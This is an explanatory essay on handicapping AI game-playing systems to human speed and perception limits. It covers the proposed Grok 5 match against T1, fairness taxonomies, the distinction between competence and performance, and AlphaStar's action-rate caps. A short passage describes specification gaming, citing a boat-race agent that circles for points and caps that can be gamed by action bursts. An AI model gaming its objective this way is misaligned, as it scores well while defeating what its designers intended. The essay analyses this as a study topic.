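# Whether AI systems should be handicapped to human-like limits

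## What it means to hold an AI system to human limits

A human-like limit, or handicap, restricts an AI system to roughly what a person could do in speed, memory, perception or resources. The idea comes mostly from games. A program that beats a human champion may have judged the position better, or it may have reacted in a few milliseconds and tracked everything on the screen at once, and the final score looks the same either way. Such fast reactions and perfect recall are built-in advantages, which a machine has by construction and a person lacks. A handicap is meant to remove these advantages from the result to show how much skill is left.

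On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model his company xAI was still building, play the best human team at League of Legends under human-like limits. In this video game, two teams of five fight in real time to destroy each other's base. Jack J (2025), in *LoL*, quotes Musk's two conditions. The model could watch the monitor only through a camera, with vision no sharper than 20/20, and its reaction latency and click rate had to be "no faster than human". T1, the South Korean team that had just won the 2025 world championship, accepted at once, Sheep Esports reported.

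T1's best-known player, Lee Sang-hyeok, who plays as Faker, later explained why he wanted a common standard for reactions when he appeared on Korean television with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. According to NOWnews, Lee Sedol warned that people react with a delay and an AI does not, so a match without limits would be extremely dangerous for Faker. Faker replied that the two sides would agree on a reaction limit. He said the match would lose its meaning if the AI could dodge every attack in 0.0 seconds. With equal reactions, judgement and positioning would decide the match.

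The match does not appear to have taken place. *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* (IBTimes Australia, April 2026) reported that nobody had confirmed a date. Grok 5 was also late. *Faker, Let's Compete* (Financial News, 2025) had reported that it was expected to launch in the first quarter of 2026, but on 10 November 2026 Musk was still forecasting that it would overtake a rival model in "2 or 3 months", according to *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (IBTimes UK, 2026). By then T1 had lost in the semi-final of the 2026 world championship, so it is no longer the best human team.

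The rule for the planned challenge leaves open which humans set the limits. Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025) took "human" to mean average human ability, while IBTimes Australia took it to mean the speed of a professional player. Professionals are presumably much quicker than the average person, so a model held to the average would start at a disadvantage. The rule covers both reaction delay, which is the time between an event and the first action that can respond to it, and click rate. Click rate is close to what players call actions per minute (APM), the number of commands a player issues in a minute, though it is often calculated over much shorter periods. A system could stay within human limits on both and still click exactly the right pixel every time, because neither of Musk's conditions mentions precision.

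### Where a limit can act

Both of Musk's conditions apply at the interface, the channel through which a system receives observations and sends actions. Replacing a data feed with a camera changes the observations, while a delay or a cap on clicks limits the actions. Having a robot use the physical controls would go further. Teslarati reported that the AI researcher Oriol Vinyals said it would be nice to see Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, work the mouse and keyboard, and that Musk liked the idea. Musk's companies have demonstrated something more modest. On 1 December 2026 Tesla and SpaceX, which had bought xAI earlier in the year, streamed a model called Groktimus playing the action game Diablo IV for three hours. The model worked from the game's images and sent keyboard and mouse commands, according to Imperatrice (2026) in *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer*. kv.by's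 *Tesla и SpaceX представили ИИ-модель Groktimus* adds that the model takes the video stream from the screen and needs no access to the game's internal data. This is much closer to a person's view than a list of coordinates would be, though a direct stream is still cleaner than the image from a camera pointed at a monitor.

A limit can instead restrict the system's resources, such as its memory, computing power and tools. With a language model, many of these belong to the harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions, so a tester can remove them without changing the model. Prior learning is also a resource, and limiting it restricts how the system prepares for a task without restricting how it performs it. For example, Sheep Esports reported that Grok 5 would have to learn League of Legends by reading and experimenting, without training data specific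 to the game.

The rules of the test, such as the time for each answer and the number of attempts, can favour the machine as easily as the person. Freedom Bunker's *FINISH HIM* (2026) describes how a YouTube channel set Anthropic's Claude against OpenAI's ChatGPT in the fighting game Mortal Kombat II. The organiser's software froze the game every 12 frames, or five times a second, and gave each model up to 20 seconds to choose its next button presses. Each model therefore had up to 100 seconds to think for each second of fighting, which no human player gets.

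Limits that sound alike have different effects depending on where they are applied. Suppose a tester wants to slow a system down. A delay at the interface doesn't change the quality of each decision, but makes it out of date when it arrives. Cutting computing power may make the decision itself worse. Shortening the time allowed for an answer hurts a system that needs long deliberation but doesn't affect one that answers instantly.

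### Seven kinds of fairness

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) is the fullest attempt to sort out what people mean when they call such contests unfair. It starts from a common view in sport that a competition is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. For example, it would be unfair to give chess players pieces according to how much weight they could lift, but it is not unfair that weightlifting favours the strong. Fairness therefore depends on what the game is supposed to be about, and players of the same game often disagree on that.

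One precedent comes from robot football, where Peter Stone and others proposed rules for a match between robots and people that would preserve "the essence of the game". Under these rules, robots should not run much faster than people can, and should communicate with each other only through sounds that people can hear. If the robots then won, most people would agree that they had won at football and not at something that resembles it.

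Canaan and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of fairness. Several examples below involve OpenAI's agents for Dota 2, a team game similar to League of Legends, and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

| Kind of fairness | What it compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side can perceive | OpenAI's agents received the health and attack value of every unit in sight; a person has to click on the units one by one |
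| Output | The actions open to each side, with their speed and precision | The same agents specified an ability and its target directly; a person needs key presses and an imprecise movement of the mouse |
| Experience | Time spent playing, and under what conditions | AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, learned by playing itself, far more often than any professional could play |
| Knowledge | Information that others have compiled | Deep Blue drew on a database of openings and endgames; most human competitions ban such aids |
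| Compute | Computing power | Deep Blue simulated future positions, which is rather like giving a person spare boards on which to try out moves |
| Psychological | Variation through fear, joy or fatigue | Kasparov pointed to fear and to the need for rest, neither of which troubled Deep Blue |
| Common-sense | General knowledge of the world | A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid |

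Limits can reduce some of these differences but not others. A tester can narrow the gaps in input and output at the interface, and can take away an opening book. Compute is harder to equalize because there is no good common unit. Power consumption is difficult to compare because a human brain also runs a body, and it is hard to say how much of its energy goes into the game. Comparing neurons with storage capacity is even worse. There seems to be no sensible handicap for the psychological gap. A tester could add noise to a program's evaluations at tense moments, but as Canaan and colleagues point out, this would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

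In 2019, they thought people were well ahead on only one dimension, common sense. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about dragons, coins and traffic signs, so this human advantage has probably shrunk, and a list of human and AI advantages can go out of date in this way.

They also notice a double standard. Competitions between people regulate input and output openly, with weight classes, separate divisions for disabled athletes and bans on certain drugs. Differences in the other five dimensions usually count as skill. Spectators praise a human player who calculates more moves ahead or keeps calm under pressure, but may call a machine unfair for the same strengths. They conclude that complete fairness would require a system essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of human experiences. They do not infer that contests short of this are worthless, and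 each dimension is a matter of degree.

### Why chess and Go raised the question less sharply

In chess and Go the players take turns, so a program gains no extra moves by answering a tenth of a second sooner. Perception hardly matters either, since both sides know the whole position. When AlphaGo played, a human assistant entered the board position into the system and placed its stones. Canaan and colleagues observe that giving AlphaGo a camera and a robotic arm might have been an interesting engineering project, but would not have made it a better Go player or a fairer opponent.

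Kasparov thought he should have had access to Deep Blue's earlier games before their match, and many commentators dismissed the machine's play as brute-force calculation. These complaints concern knowledge, computing power and nerves, which are all part of how a player thinks, and it is difficult to say which kinds of thinking should not count in chess.

Video games made the limits of human hands and eyes relevant. They run in almost continuous time, and a match involves far more decisions than a board game. One estimate cited by Canaan and colleagues puts the depth of a game of StarCraft at 36,000, compared with roughly 200 for Go. A small advantage in speed can therefore matter thousands of times in a match. Critics said DeepMind's StarCraft program AlphaStar was too efficient at controlling many units at once. When OpenAI's Dota 2 agents beat the world champions OG in 2019, OG's captain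 Johan Sundstein said he was uncomfortable with a machine being able to "out-reflex" him again and again, though he accepted the loss, according to Sheep Esports.

AI systems are sometimes slower than humans. Most agents that operate a computer through a language model work in a loop of taking a screenshot, thinking, and acting. 量子位's *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！* (2026) remarks that this is good enough for filling in a form, and that a turn-based game gives the AI plenty of time to think, but that in Diablo IV the character would die before the model had finished processing the screenshot. A cap at human reaction speed would not affect such a system, which is already much slower than the cap. Groktimus processes continuous video to escape this loop, and a cap could matter for a system that does escape it.

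### How training uses an advantage

Many game-playing systems learn by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a score, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to higher scores more likely. An early success was TD-Gammon, a backgammon program by Gerald Tesauro at IBM. It played against itself and kept adjusting its forecast of who would win towards what happened next. According to Canaan and colleagues, its last version lost a 40-game series to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point, and its games persuaded human experts to change how they played several opening rolls. Fast reactions don't help in backgammon, so the program's strength came from good judgement learned in training.

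In a real-time game, training rewards a win through inhumanly fast clicking as much as a win through planning, and if speed is easier to learn, the system may well come to rely on it. A handicap during training pushes the system to find other ways to win. If testers add the handicap only for the match, they take away a habit the system may depend on, and the result could understate how well the system would have played if it had trained under the limit from the start.

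This is close to a wider problem called specification gaming, which means scoring well by the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. A program that earns points for hitting targets in a boat race might circle a spot where the targets reappear and never finish. Superhuman clicking in StarCraft counts as specification gaming if the designers wanted to study strategy, but not if they just wanted the program to win. Handicaps can be gamed too. A cap on clicks averaged over a minute still permits a burst no human could match in the two seconds that decide a fight.

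### The case for limits, and the case against

Faker's argument for human limits is about measurement. A win is better evidence of judgement when both sides play at the same speed. This relies on a distinction between competence, which is what a system can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. The argument from fairness is that a contest against people should be decided by the skills the game is about, not by an advantage that no human opponent could have acquired. The argument from safety applies outside contests. People are more likely to notice and stop a mistake when a system acts at a pace they can follow.

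One objection is that the human standard is arbitrary, because the speed of human nerves does not mark the point where quickness stops being part of skill. The other is that systems in real use will not be handicapped, so a test that handicaps them may measure something nobody will deploy. Canaan and colleagues themselves accept much of the second objection. They note that a very high rate of action can seem unfair in a game but be "extremely desirable" in practical work that needs fast responses and more information than any person could take in.

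## The argument that limits isolate the skill being tested

To win at League of Legends, a team has to notice what is happening, decide what to do, and carry out the decision with a mouse and keyboard before the chance has gone. An ordinary program can detect a change on the screen and issue a command sooner than any person, so nobody needs a match to learn which side is better at those things. It is much less obvious whether a machine plans better than five professionals, and this is what Faker wanted the match to decide. The argument for limits is that if a tester makes the two sides equal in the abilities where the better side is already known, any remaining difference in the result must come from the other abilities.

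*When Are We Done with Games?* takes roughly this approach. It proposes judging the fairness of contests between AI and people only by motor and perceptual factors (how each side can act and what it can perceive), and otherwise treats the players as black boxes. This is practical because nobody has to work out how much computing power is equivalent to a brain. Any advantage in memory, knowledge or calculation therefore counts as skill.

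### Two systems with the same win rate

The logic is easier to see in a small model. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let p be the probability that the AI wins a game, and suppose that

ln(p / (1 − p)) = strategy gap + speed gap

The left-hand side is the log-odds of an AI win. Log-odds of 0 mean an even match, +1 means the AI wins about 73% of games, and −1 means it wins about 27%. Each gap measures how far the AI is ahead of its opponent in that ability, so a negative gap favours the human side.

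Suppose an AI wins 73% of its games. Its log-odds of winning are about 1, so its strategy gap and speed gap must add up to about 1, but many pairs of numbers have that sum. The AI could be a weak strategist (−1) with a large advantage in speed (+2), or a good strategist (+1) that is no faster than its opponents (0). Playing more games would only measure the 73% more precisely, whereas capping the AI's speed at its opponents' level would set the speed gap to zero. The weak strategist would then win about 27% of its games, and the good strategist would still win about 73%.

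| System | Strategy gap | Speed gap | Wins without a cap | Wins with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, but a weak strategist | −1 | +2 | 73% | 27% |
| Good strategist at human speed | +1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |

Critics who complained about AlphaStar's control of many units at once suspected, in effect, that it belonged in the top row.

Even with a cap, telling these systems apart would take a fair number of games. A system that wins 27% of single games still wins a best-of-five series about one time in eight, so a single televised match would be fairly weak evidence, even under perfect limits.

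The model also relies on assumptions that may well be false, such as that the gaps simply add. Fast reactions are probably worth more to a player who knows which fights to pick, and a clever plan is worth little to a player who can't execute it in time. Someone could even argue that skill and speed can't be separated in such games. A tester can look for this kind of interaction by measuring performance at several levels of the limit, which gives a handicap curve instead of a single score.

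Another assumption is that the cap does not harm strategy. Suppose the good strategist learned its plans at full speed, and the cap makes those plans worse by 1.5 on the log-odds scale. It would then win only 38% of its games, and a tester who trusted the model would call it a weak strategist. The cap also has to remove the whole speed advantage. If the fast system kept +1.5 of its original +2, it would still win 62% of its games and be mistaken for a good strategist.

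Finally, "strategy" in the model means everything the tester didn't cap, including memory, aim and knowledge of the game, and it need not be a single number. After its Dota 2 agents beat OG, OpenAI let the public play them for four days. Canaan and colleagues report that the agents won 99.4% of competitive games but lost ten in a row to one human team. That team had presumably found a weakness that the average win rate didn't show. Canaan and colleagues also cite AI researcher Mike Cook's warning that playing well in a few parts of the game, such as fights between whole teams, could make the agents seem more competent overall than they were.

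### What a system can do and what it shows

The argument borrows the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky introduced it in 1965 to separate what speakers know about their language from what they say. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that researchers who compare people with machines had neglected it. He notes that people who know how to conjugate "swim" occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday". Listeners also lose track of a sentence with too many nested clauses because they run out of working memory, although they understand the grammar.

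Poor control of their hands may hide what infants know about gravity. Babies drop their favourite toys without seeming to worry about the fall, but this may be because they have trouble holding on to them. Psychologists therefore used a test that needs no hands. They showed infants puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants looked longer at the floating object, as if it surprised them. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along.

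The same method can confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up around English speakers don't learn to speak, but they may just have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but he learned far fewer words than children with similar experience and never acquired the syntax. Because signing doesn't need a vocal tract, this failure is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

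In both cases, researchers changed the test so that an ability they weren't studying could no longer determine the result. A speed cap in a video game is supposed to do the same.

### Three guidelines for a fair comparison

Firestone proposes three guidelines for "species-fair" comparisons. Testers can put human-like limits on machines, put machine-like limits on people, or fit the task to each. He illustrates them mostly with image recognition, particularly adversarial images, which are designed to make a machine misclassify them.

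A change to a photograph that people barely notice can make a neural network misclassify it. Some researchers took this as a sign that machines process images very differently from people, but human vision is blurry away from the centre of gaze, so people may never receive the detail that misleads the machine. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave each of ten image-recognition networks an artificial retina, a layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. They then computed alterations that made these networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog, and showed the altered pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds at a time.

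The alterations misled people as well. Of the 35 participants who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate on the altered pictures than on clean ones. To test whether the alterations just made the pictures harder to see, the experiment included a control with the same alteration turned upside down. On average, people made fewer mistakes with this version. In another condition, neither available answer was correct; for example, a participant might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. People chose the answer that the alteration favoured more often than chance would predict.

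In Firestone's interpretation, a superficial limit on the machines' input reduced a difference that others had attributed to deeper processing, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds.

The experiment also limited the people, by giving them little time to look, and the alterations generally did not fool people who could look without a time limit. Nor did the experiment isolate the effect of the artificial retina. Elsayed and colleagues suspected the retina mattered, but they offered only a preliminary comparison on a single cat picture from outside the experiment.

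Some networks confidently label meaningless patterns as familiar objects. A person might describe one of these patterns as vertical bars on a swirling background, but the network is limited to a fixed list of labels and outputs "crossword puzzle". In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) put people under a similar restriction. They showed 200 participants 48 such patterns, each with the network's label and a label from one of the other patterns, and asked which label the network had chosen. Participants picked the network's label 74% of the time, against 50% by chance.

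In a later version, participants saw all 48 labels and picked the best one for each picture, without trying to guess what a machine would say. 90% of them still agreed with the network more often than chance. At least some of the strangeness of the network's answers therefore came from the list it had to choose from. But agreement above chance is a modest standard. In another 48-label version, the network's label was among the participants' five most popular answers for only 63% of the images.

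Sometimes giving everyone the same test is unfair. Psychologists who study how different species learn from rewards may give rats water and human adults money, because money does not reward a rat. Firestone's case study is an experiment in which Ullman and colleagues found that people can recognise an aeroplane from a small piece of a photograph showing its cockpit and wheel, but that their accuracy falls sharply if the piece gets any smaller. The accuracy of neural networks declined gradually on the same pieces, so Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision depends on discrete features in a way that machine vision does not.

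However, they had chosen those pieces by testing people. When Funke and colleagues chose pieces by testing a network instead, the network's accuracy collapsed just as suddenly. People and networks still relied on different parts of a picture, but Firestone considers this less significant than a difference in the basic process of recognition.

He also describes a machine counterpart to Nim. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks on simple drawings. The networks easily learned to judge whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but were at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People needed six examples to learn one such problem, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million. Poor eyesight, a restrictive list of labels and a task designed for people did not seem to explain this, so Firestone took it as evidence of a real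 gap in networks of that type.

### From excusing failures to discounting wins

Nearly all of this work explains why a machine failed, and Firestone states that machine failures are his focus. The case for handicaps instead rests on the claim that a machine may win without having the skill being tested. The distinction only partly supports this further step.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that performance can overstate or understate competence. A student who cheats can pass without knowing the subject, and an anxious student may fail despite knowing it. Firestone also accepts that there can be "performance without competence". In a brief mention of games, he says that a constant view of the whole map, fast calculation and superhuman response times could all help explain why game-playing systems use strategies that experts find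 strange, and he cites Canaan and colleagues for the suggestion that a level playing field could produce more humanlike strategies. But this conjecture is about style, and a system that plays more like a person could still be a better or worse strategist than its opponent.

But a fast machine isn't much like a cheating student. Millière and Rathkopf's own example of a machine without competence is one that adds by looking up memorised sums, and so fails on any sum missing from its table. They judge a machine by how general and flexible its method is, not by whether people use the same one. Superhuman reactions do well by this standard, since they also work in fights the system has never seen.

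*Just aware enough* (2026) summarises a similar definition by Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries" under appropriate conditions. By this definition, a system that reliably wins at League of Legends through speed is capable of winning the game, though it may lack the narrower skill of planning well.

The tester has to name the skill being tested before discounting a failure. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand of the test auxiliary if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability the tester wants to measure. For example, a language model may do badly when asked which of two sentences is grammatical, yet assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. Making explicit judgements about grammar is a separate ability from tracking it.

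This criterion can be reversed to cover advantages. An advantage is auxiliary if it raises the win rate and is conceptually independent of the ability under test. Reaction speed seems to qualify in a test of strategy, but not in a test of overall skill at League of Legends, because quick reactions are part of what makes a professional good. Calculating many moves ahead in chess doesn't qualify even in a test of strategy. Dismissing it because people calculate less would be close to what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, the refusal to recognise a competence because the machine's method differs from the human one.

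A handicap also differs from the puppet show in the infant experiments because it adds an obstacle instead of removing one, and that obstacle may hide competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe language models that fail a problem when they can generate only a little intermediate reasoning and solve it when they can generate more. They warn against treating the failure as reliable evidence of incompetence. The same caution applies to a system that loses under a cap.

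Under the two-factor model, a tester can still put limits on the strategy gap. Suppose the machine is at least as fast as its opponent, and the cap removes any speed advantage but may also damage the machine's strategy by an unknown amount. The log-odds of winning without the cap are then an upper limit on the strategy gap, since speed may account for part of them. The log-odds with the cap are a lower limit, since the damage can only make the machine look worse. If a system wins 73% of games both ways, its strategy gap must be +1. If it drops from 73% to 27%, its strategy gap could be anywhere from −1 to +1, because it may be a weak strategist that relied on speed or a good one whose strategy the cap damaged. Winning under human-like limits is therefore stronger evidence of skill than losing is evidence of a lack of skill.

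A fair comparison sometimes requires helping the machine. Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models on sentences with difficult nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had not. According to Millière and Rathkopf, when Lampinen gave models a few examples first, the models did as well as people or better. A tester who removes a machine's advantages but leaves such disadvantages in place will underestimate it.

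Human results also depend on more than the skill being tested. *H-ARC* (2024), which measured how well people solve the puzzles in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, cautions that its averages might change with different pay, more time pressure or a broader sample of people. If a human team had a bad day in a match, the AI would look like a better strategist, even if its speed were perfectly capped.

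A tester could also investigate a win without handicapping the machine, by leaving it at full speed and changing the map or the rules. Canaan and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who observed that people tend to infer competence from performance. They might expect the world's best Go player to manage on a board of a different size, or to be able to lose on purpose, but most game-playing systems of the time could not transfer their skill like this. Changing the map or the rules would show whether the machine's play generalises, but a large speed advantage could also make up for poor strategy on an unfamiliar map, so the tester would probably still want to cap speed.

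## Capping the rate of action: the AlphaStar matches

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, played against people under two different caps on its rate of action. Under the first cap, in December 2018, it beat two professionals 10–0, and many players complained that it had won by acting faster than any person can. DeepMind tightened the cap for a second trial in 2019, in which AlphaStar reached the top league of the game's online rankings.

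In StarCraft II, each player gathers resources, builds bases and armies, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings. Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, which have different units and need different strategies. A player has to run an economy while controlling dozens of units in battle, and good control can let a smaller army beat a larger one.

### Ten wins

On 12 December 2018 AlphaStar won all five games against Dario Wünsch (TLO), who normally played Zerg but used Protoss for this match. A week later, after more training, it won all five against Grzegorz Komincz (MaNa), one of the ten strongest Protoss players in the world. DeepMind kept the results secret until a live broadcast on 24 January 2019.

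AlphaStar received a list of units with their properties and sent its commands straight to the game, without a screen, mouse or keyboard, so it could not press the wrong key or miss a target. It also saw every part of the map that its units could see, while MaNa and TLO had to move a camera and could look at only one area at a time.

DeepMind limited AlphaStar's speed, and its announcement of the results, *AlphaStar* (2019), presented the system as slower than its opponents. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute (APM), against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Five days later, DeepMind clarified that TLO's figure was so high because he used rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions (roughly, those that change something in the game) were sometimes faster than either player's.

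### Why the averages misled

Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined what the players were doing when they acted fastest. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 actions per minute (APM) and MaNa averaged 270. AlphaStar's highest rate over five seconds was also lower, at 495 APM to MaNa's 615.

MaNa reached his peak rate of action early in the game, when little was happening. He was using hotkeys to switch back and forth between his workers and his main building, mostly without giving either an order, and may just have been warming up his fingers. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won it the game. It was moving units into MaNa's base and keeping them bunched together, shooting the most vulnerable enemies first, and lifting others off the ground to disable them, all while keeping production going at home.

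An average counts these two kinds of action equally. Korzekwa tested this by playing two games against the built-in AI, giving as many pointless commands as he could in one of them. His APM rose from 50 to 130, but he thought the two games went about equally well.

Even when people act quickly for a good reason, many of the actions are easy. Korzekwa describes ten seconds in which Serral, then a top player, averaged 600 APM, or about 100 actions in total. About a third of them came from holding down a key that repeated the same production order, which made the sequence much easier than making 100 separate decisions and clicking precisely on 100 targets.

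### How fast people act in a fight

Korzekwa therefore compared AlphaStar's speed in combat with that of professionals in combat. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit which professionals were exceptionally fast, collected 51 recorded games, and analysed 15 of them in five-second stretches. Professionals often reached 550 to 600 APM outside combat but usually peaked at 200 to 350 during it. Some combat peaks were higher, but these seemed to include repeated clicks and production orders, and he was not confident that anyone had exceeded 400 to 450 without them. One player won with a combat peak of 215, although Korzekwa may have missed a higher peak in the same game.

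AlphaStar's peak speed in combat was almost 500 actions per minute (APM) or higher in every game it won against MaNa. Korzekwa found 14 cases in which it averaged more than 400 APM over five seconds of combat, and six in which it sustained more than 500 APM for more than five seconds. It did this with perfect accuracy and no wasted clicks. He concluded that AlphaStar's speed had substantially influenced the match and was probably why it won.

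I'd separate these two claims, were this a courtroom.

There is good evidence that speed influenced the match, but weaker evidence that it decided the result. The figure of almost 500 is the speed AlphaStar reached in its wins, and nobody tested whether it would have won at a lower speed. An agent that started a fight at a good moment might have won it even while acting more slowly.

Korzekwa also lists several weaknesses in his method. He is not an expert player, and he judged by eye whether a player was mainly fighting. His software sometimes misplaced events by a few seconds, which matters a lot when each stretch lasts only five. The five-second length was somewhat arbitrary, and a few Reddit users had chosen the players. Their choice probably favours the humans, since he was looking for unusually fast players. He still found nobody who clearly matched AlphaStar in combat.

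### What a cap over a time window allows

After the broadcast, Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, explained that DeepMind had based the first cap on human statistics. The cap applied four limits at once, and the software ignored any action that exceeded them.

| Window | Cap | Actions allowed in the window |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 600 APM | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 APM | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 APM | 160 |
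| 60 seconds | 300 APM | 300 |

A cap of 600 APM measured over five seconds allows 50 actions in that time, however they are spaced. An agent could wait four seconds and then take all 50 in the fifth, at a rate of 3,000 APM.

AlphaStar itself was probably a little slower than that. The game advances in steps of 45 milliseconds, and the later version of AlphaStar took at most one action per step. If the earlier version worked the same way, 50 actions would have taken at least 2.25 seconds. That is still about 1,300 APM, roughly four times the top of the usual human range in combat.

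The longer windows limit how often an agent can do this, but they allow two such bursts in 15 seconds and six in a minute. An agent that did nothing between bursts would average 300 APM, which looks human. Korzekwa thought AlphaStar did something similar, saving much of its allowance for moments when it could destroy enemy units.

A shorter window would prevent the worst bursts, but it would also block some things that people do easily, such as holding down a key to repeat an order. The tester would then have to decide whether each repeat counts as an action. The game's own counter also counts some actions more than once, so the APM that viewers saw on screen could exceed DeepMind's cap without AlphaStar having broken it.

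### The game with a camera

During the January broadcast, MaNa played a new version of AlphaStar that could see only about one screen of the map at a time and had to use actions to move its view. He won by harassing it in a way it handled badly. His win does not prove that the December agents had won because they could see the whole map, since the camera was not the only difference between them and the new version.

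DeepMind trained the new agent for seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. The agents that played TLO had about as much training as the new one, and lost 94% of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. MaNa had also already played five games against AlphaStar. The December agents may have had the same weakness he found in the new one, since each played him only once.

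Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were the main causes. The new agent seemed worse at dealing with events on opposite sides of the map, as one would expect if the camera hindered it. But he found it hard to rule out that the weakness had been there all along, and a single game is too little evidence to tell.

DeepMind drew a much more favourable conclusion from its own tests. An agent trained with a camera became almost as strong as one trained without it, judging by games against other agents. DeepMind said this suggested that AlphaStar had beaten the professionals through better decisions rather than its click rate, reaction time or view of the map. But the comparison changed only the view of the map, so it doesn't show whether click rate mattered.

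DeepMind later published a cleaner test of the camera in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019), which compared two agents that had only learned to imitate people. The one without a camera beat the game's built-in elite bot in 96% of games, and the one with a camera beat it in 87%. The camera therefore made the agent weaker, at least at this early stage of training.

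### A tighter cap on the ladder

In July 2019 DeepMind announced that AlphaStar would play anonymously on the European ladder against players who had opted in. DeepMind had worked out new limits with professional players and Blizzard, the game's maker. AlphaStar now had to view the map through the game's camera and could execute at most 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds, compared with 50 actions under the old cap. It also had a delay of about 110 milliseconds between observing the game and acting, and it observed the game only every 370 milliseconds on average.

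The new cap shortened the bursts but still allowed all 22 actions within about one second. It is also hard to compare with human actions per minute (APM). The cap works out to 264 APM, but the game's counter counts actions differently and so recorded much higher peaks for AlphaStar.

By the game's count of effective actions, AlphaStar averaged 187 per minute as Protoss, compared with 165 for human players. In the fastest moments, at the 99.9th percentile, it reached 503 and the humans reached 739. Even this measure is imperfect. The highest human figure for Zerg was 4,166, and nobody can press separate keys that fast, so the count presumably includes orders that a player repeated by holding down a key.

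AlphaStar played 30 final games with each race and won 61 of the 90. Its ratings placed it in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. This was impressive, but less dominant than the 10–0 score had suggested. Its best rating, 6,275 as Protoss, was slightly below TLO's rating of about 6,336.

The tighter cap may explain some of this difference, but the match conditions and training time had also changed. The December agents played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map, whereas the ladder agents played all three races on four maps. The ladder agents had also trained for 44 days instead of 14. Comparing the two trials therefore can't show how much of AlphaStar's early success came from speed.

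AlphaStar's opponents in the ladder games also did not know they were playing it, so they could not look for its weaknesses over many games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how easily people could exploit it if they played it repeatedly. In recorded games that players believed were against AlphaStar, Korzekwa saw it trap itself behind its own buildings, crowd its army into dangerous bottlenecks and persist with failing tactics.

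TLO said AlphaStar's control was excellent but did not feel superhuman, and that overall it felt "very fair". He knew the game far better than most possible judges, but he had helped set the limits and was an author of the paper. MaNa, who had lost to the earlier version, said in DeepMind's October 2019 *AlphaStar* announcement that the new caps and camera made for compelling games, and that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

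### Performance at different caps

Vinyals and colleagues also ran an experiment that comes much closer to isolating the effect of the cap. They trained agents under several caps and rated each one over 11,000 games against other agents, using the Elo scale, on which stronger players have higher numbers. A bot that never acts scored 0, and the built-in elite bot scored 603.

| Cap, as a share of the ladder cap | Elo rating |
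|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No cap | 1,392 |

Agents became stronger as the cap rose to the ladder level but, surprisingly, weaker when it rose further. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that agents allowed more actions may have spent their training refining control of units in battle instead of learning a wider range of strategies. If so, the cap pushed the agents to learn strategy as well as making the contest fairer.

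They did not test that explanation. The simplified experiment used one map, one race and limited training, and all the opponents were machines. With longer training, the agents without a cap might also have learned the strategies and overtaken the capped agents. The curve also doesn't show that extra speed is useless against people, who can't match it.

### Did imitation force DeepMind to set a loose cap?

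Some critics suggested that the first cap was so generous because AlphaStar began by imitating recorded human games, in which players make many unnecessary clicks. An agent that copied this habit would waste most of its actions under a tight cap, so DeepMind might have had to raise the cap until the agent could take enough useful ones. Further training could then have taught the agent to use the spare actions for superhuman control in battle.

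Vinyals confirmed the first part of this claim, that imitation had made the agents "spammy", for example by repeating move commands. The later cap on non-duplicate actions also makes sense as a response to this. But the critics had no direct evidence that DeepMind had tried a tighter cap in 2018 and found that the agents played badly.

The 2019 results are evidence against the idea that imitation makes a loose cap necessary. The ladder agents had also started by imitating people, and Vinyals and colleagues report that the 22-action cap did not hurt an agent trained by imitation alone. In the experiment with different caps, even a cap half as high made almost no difference.

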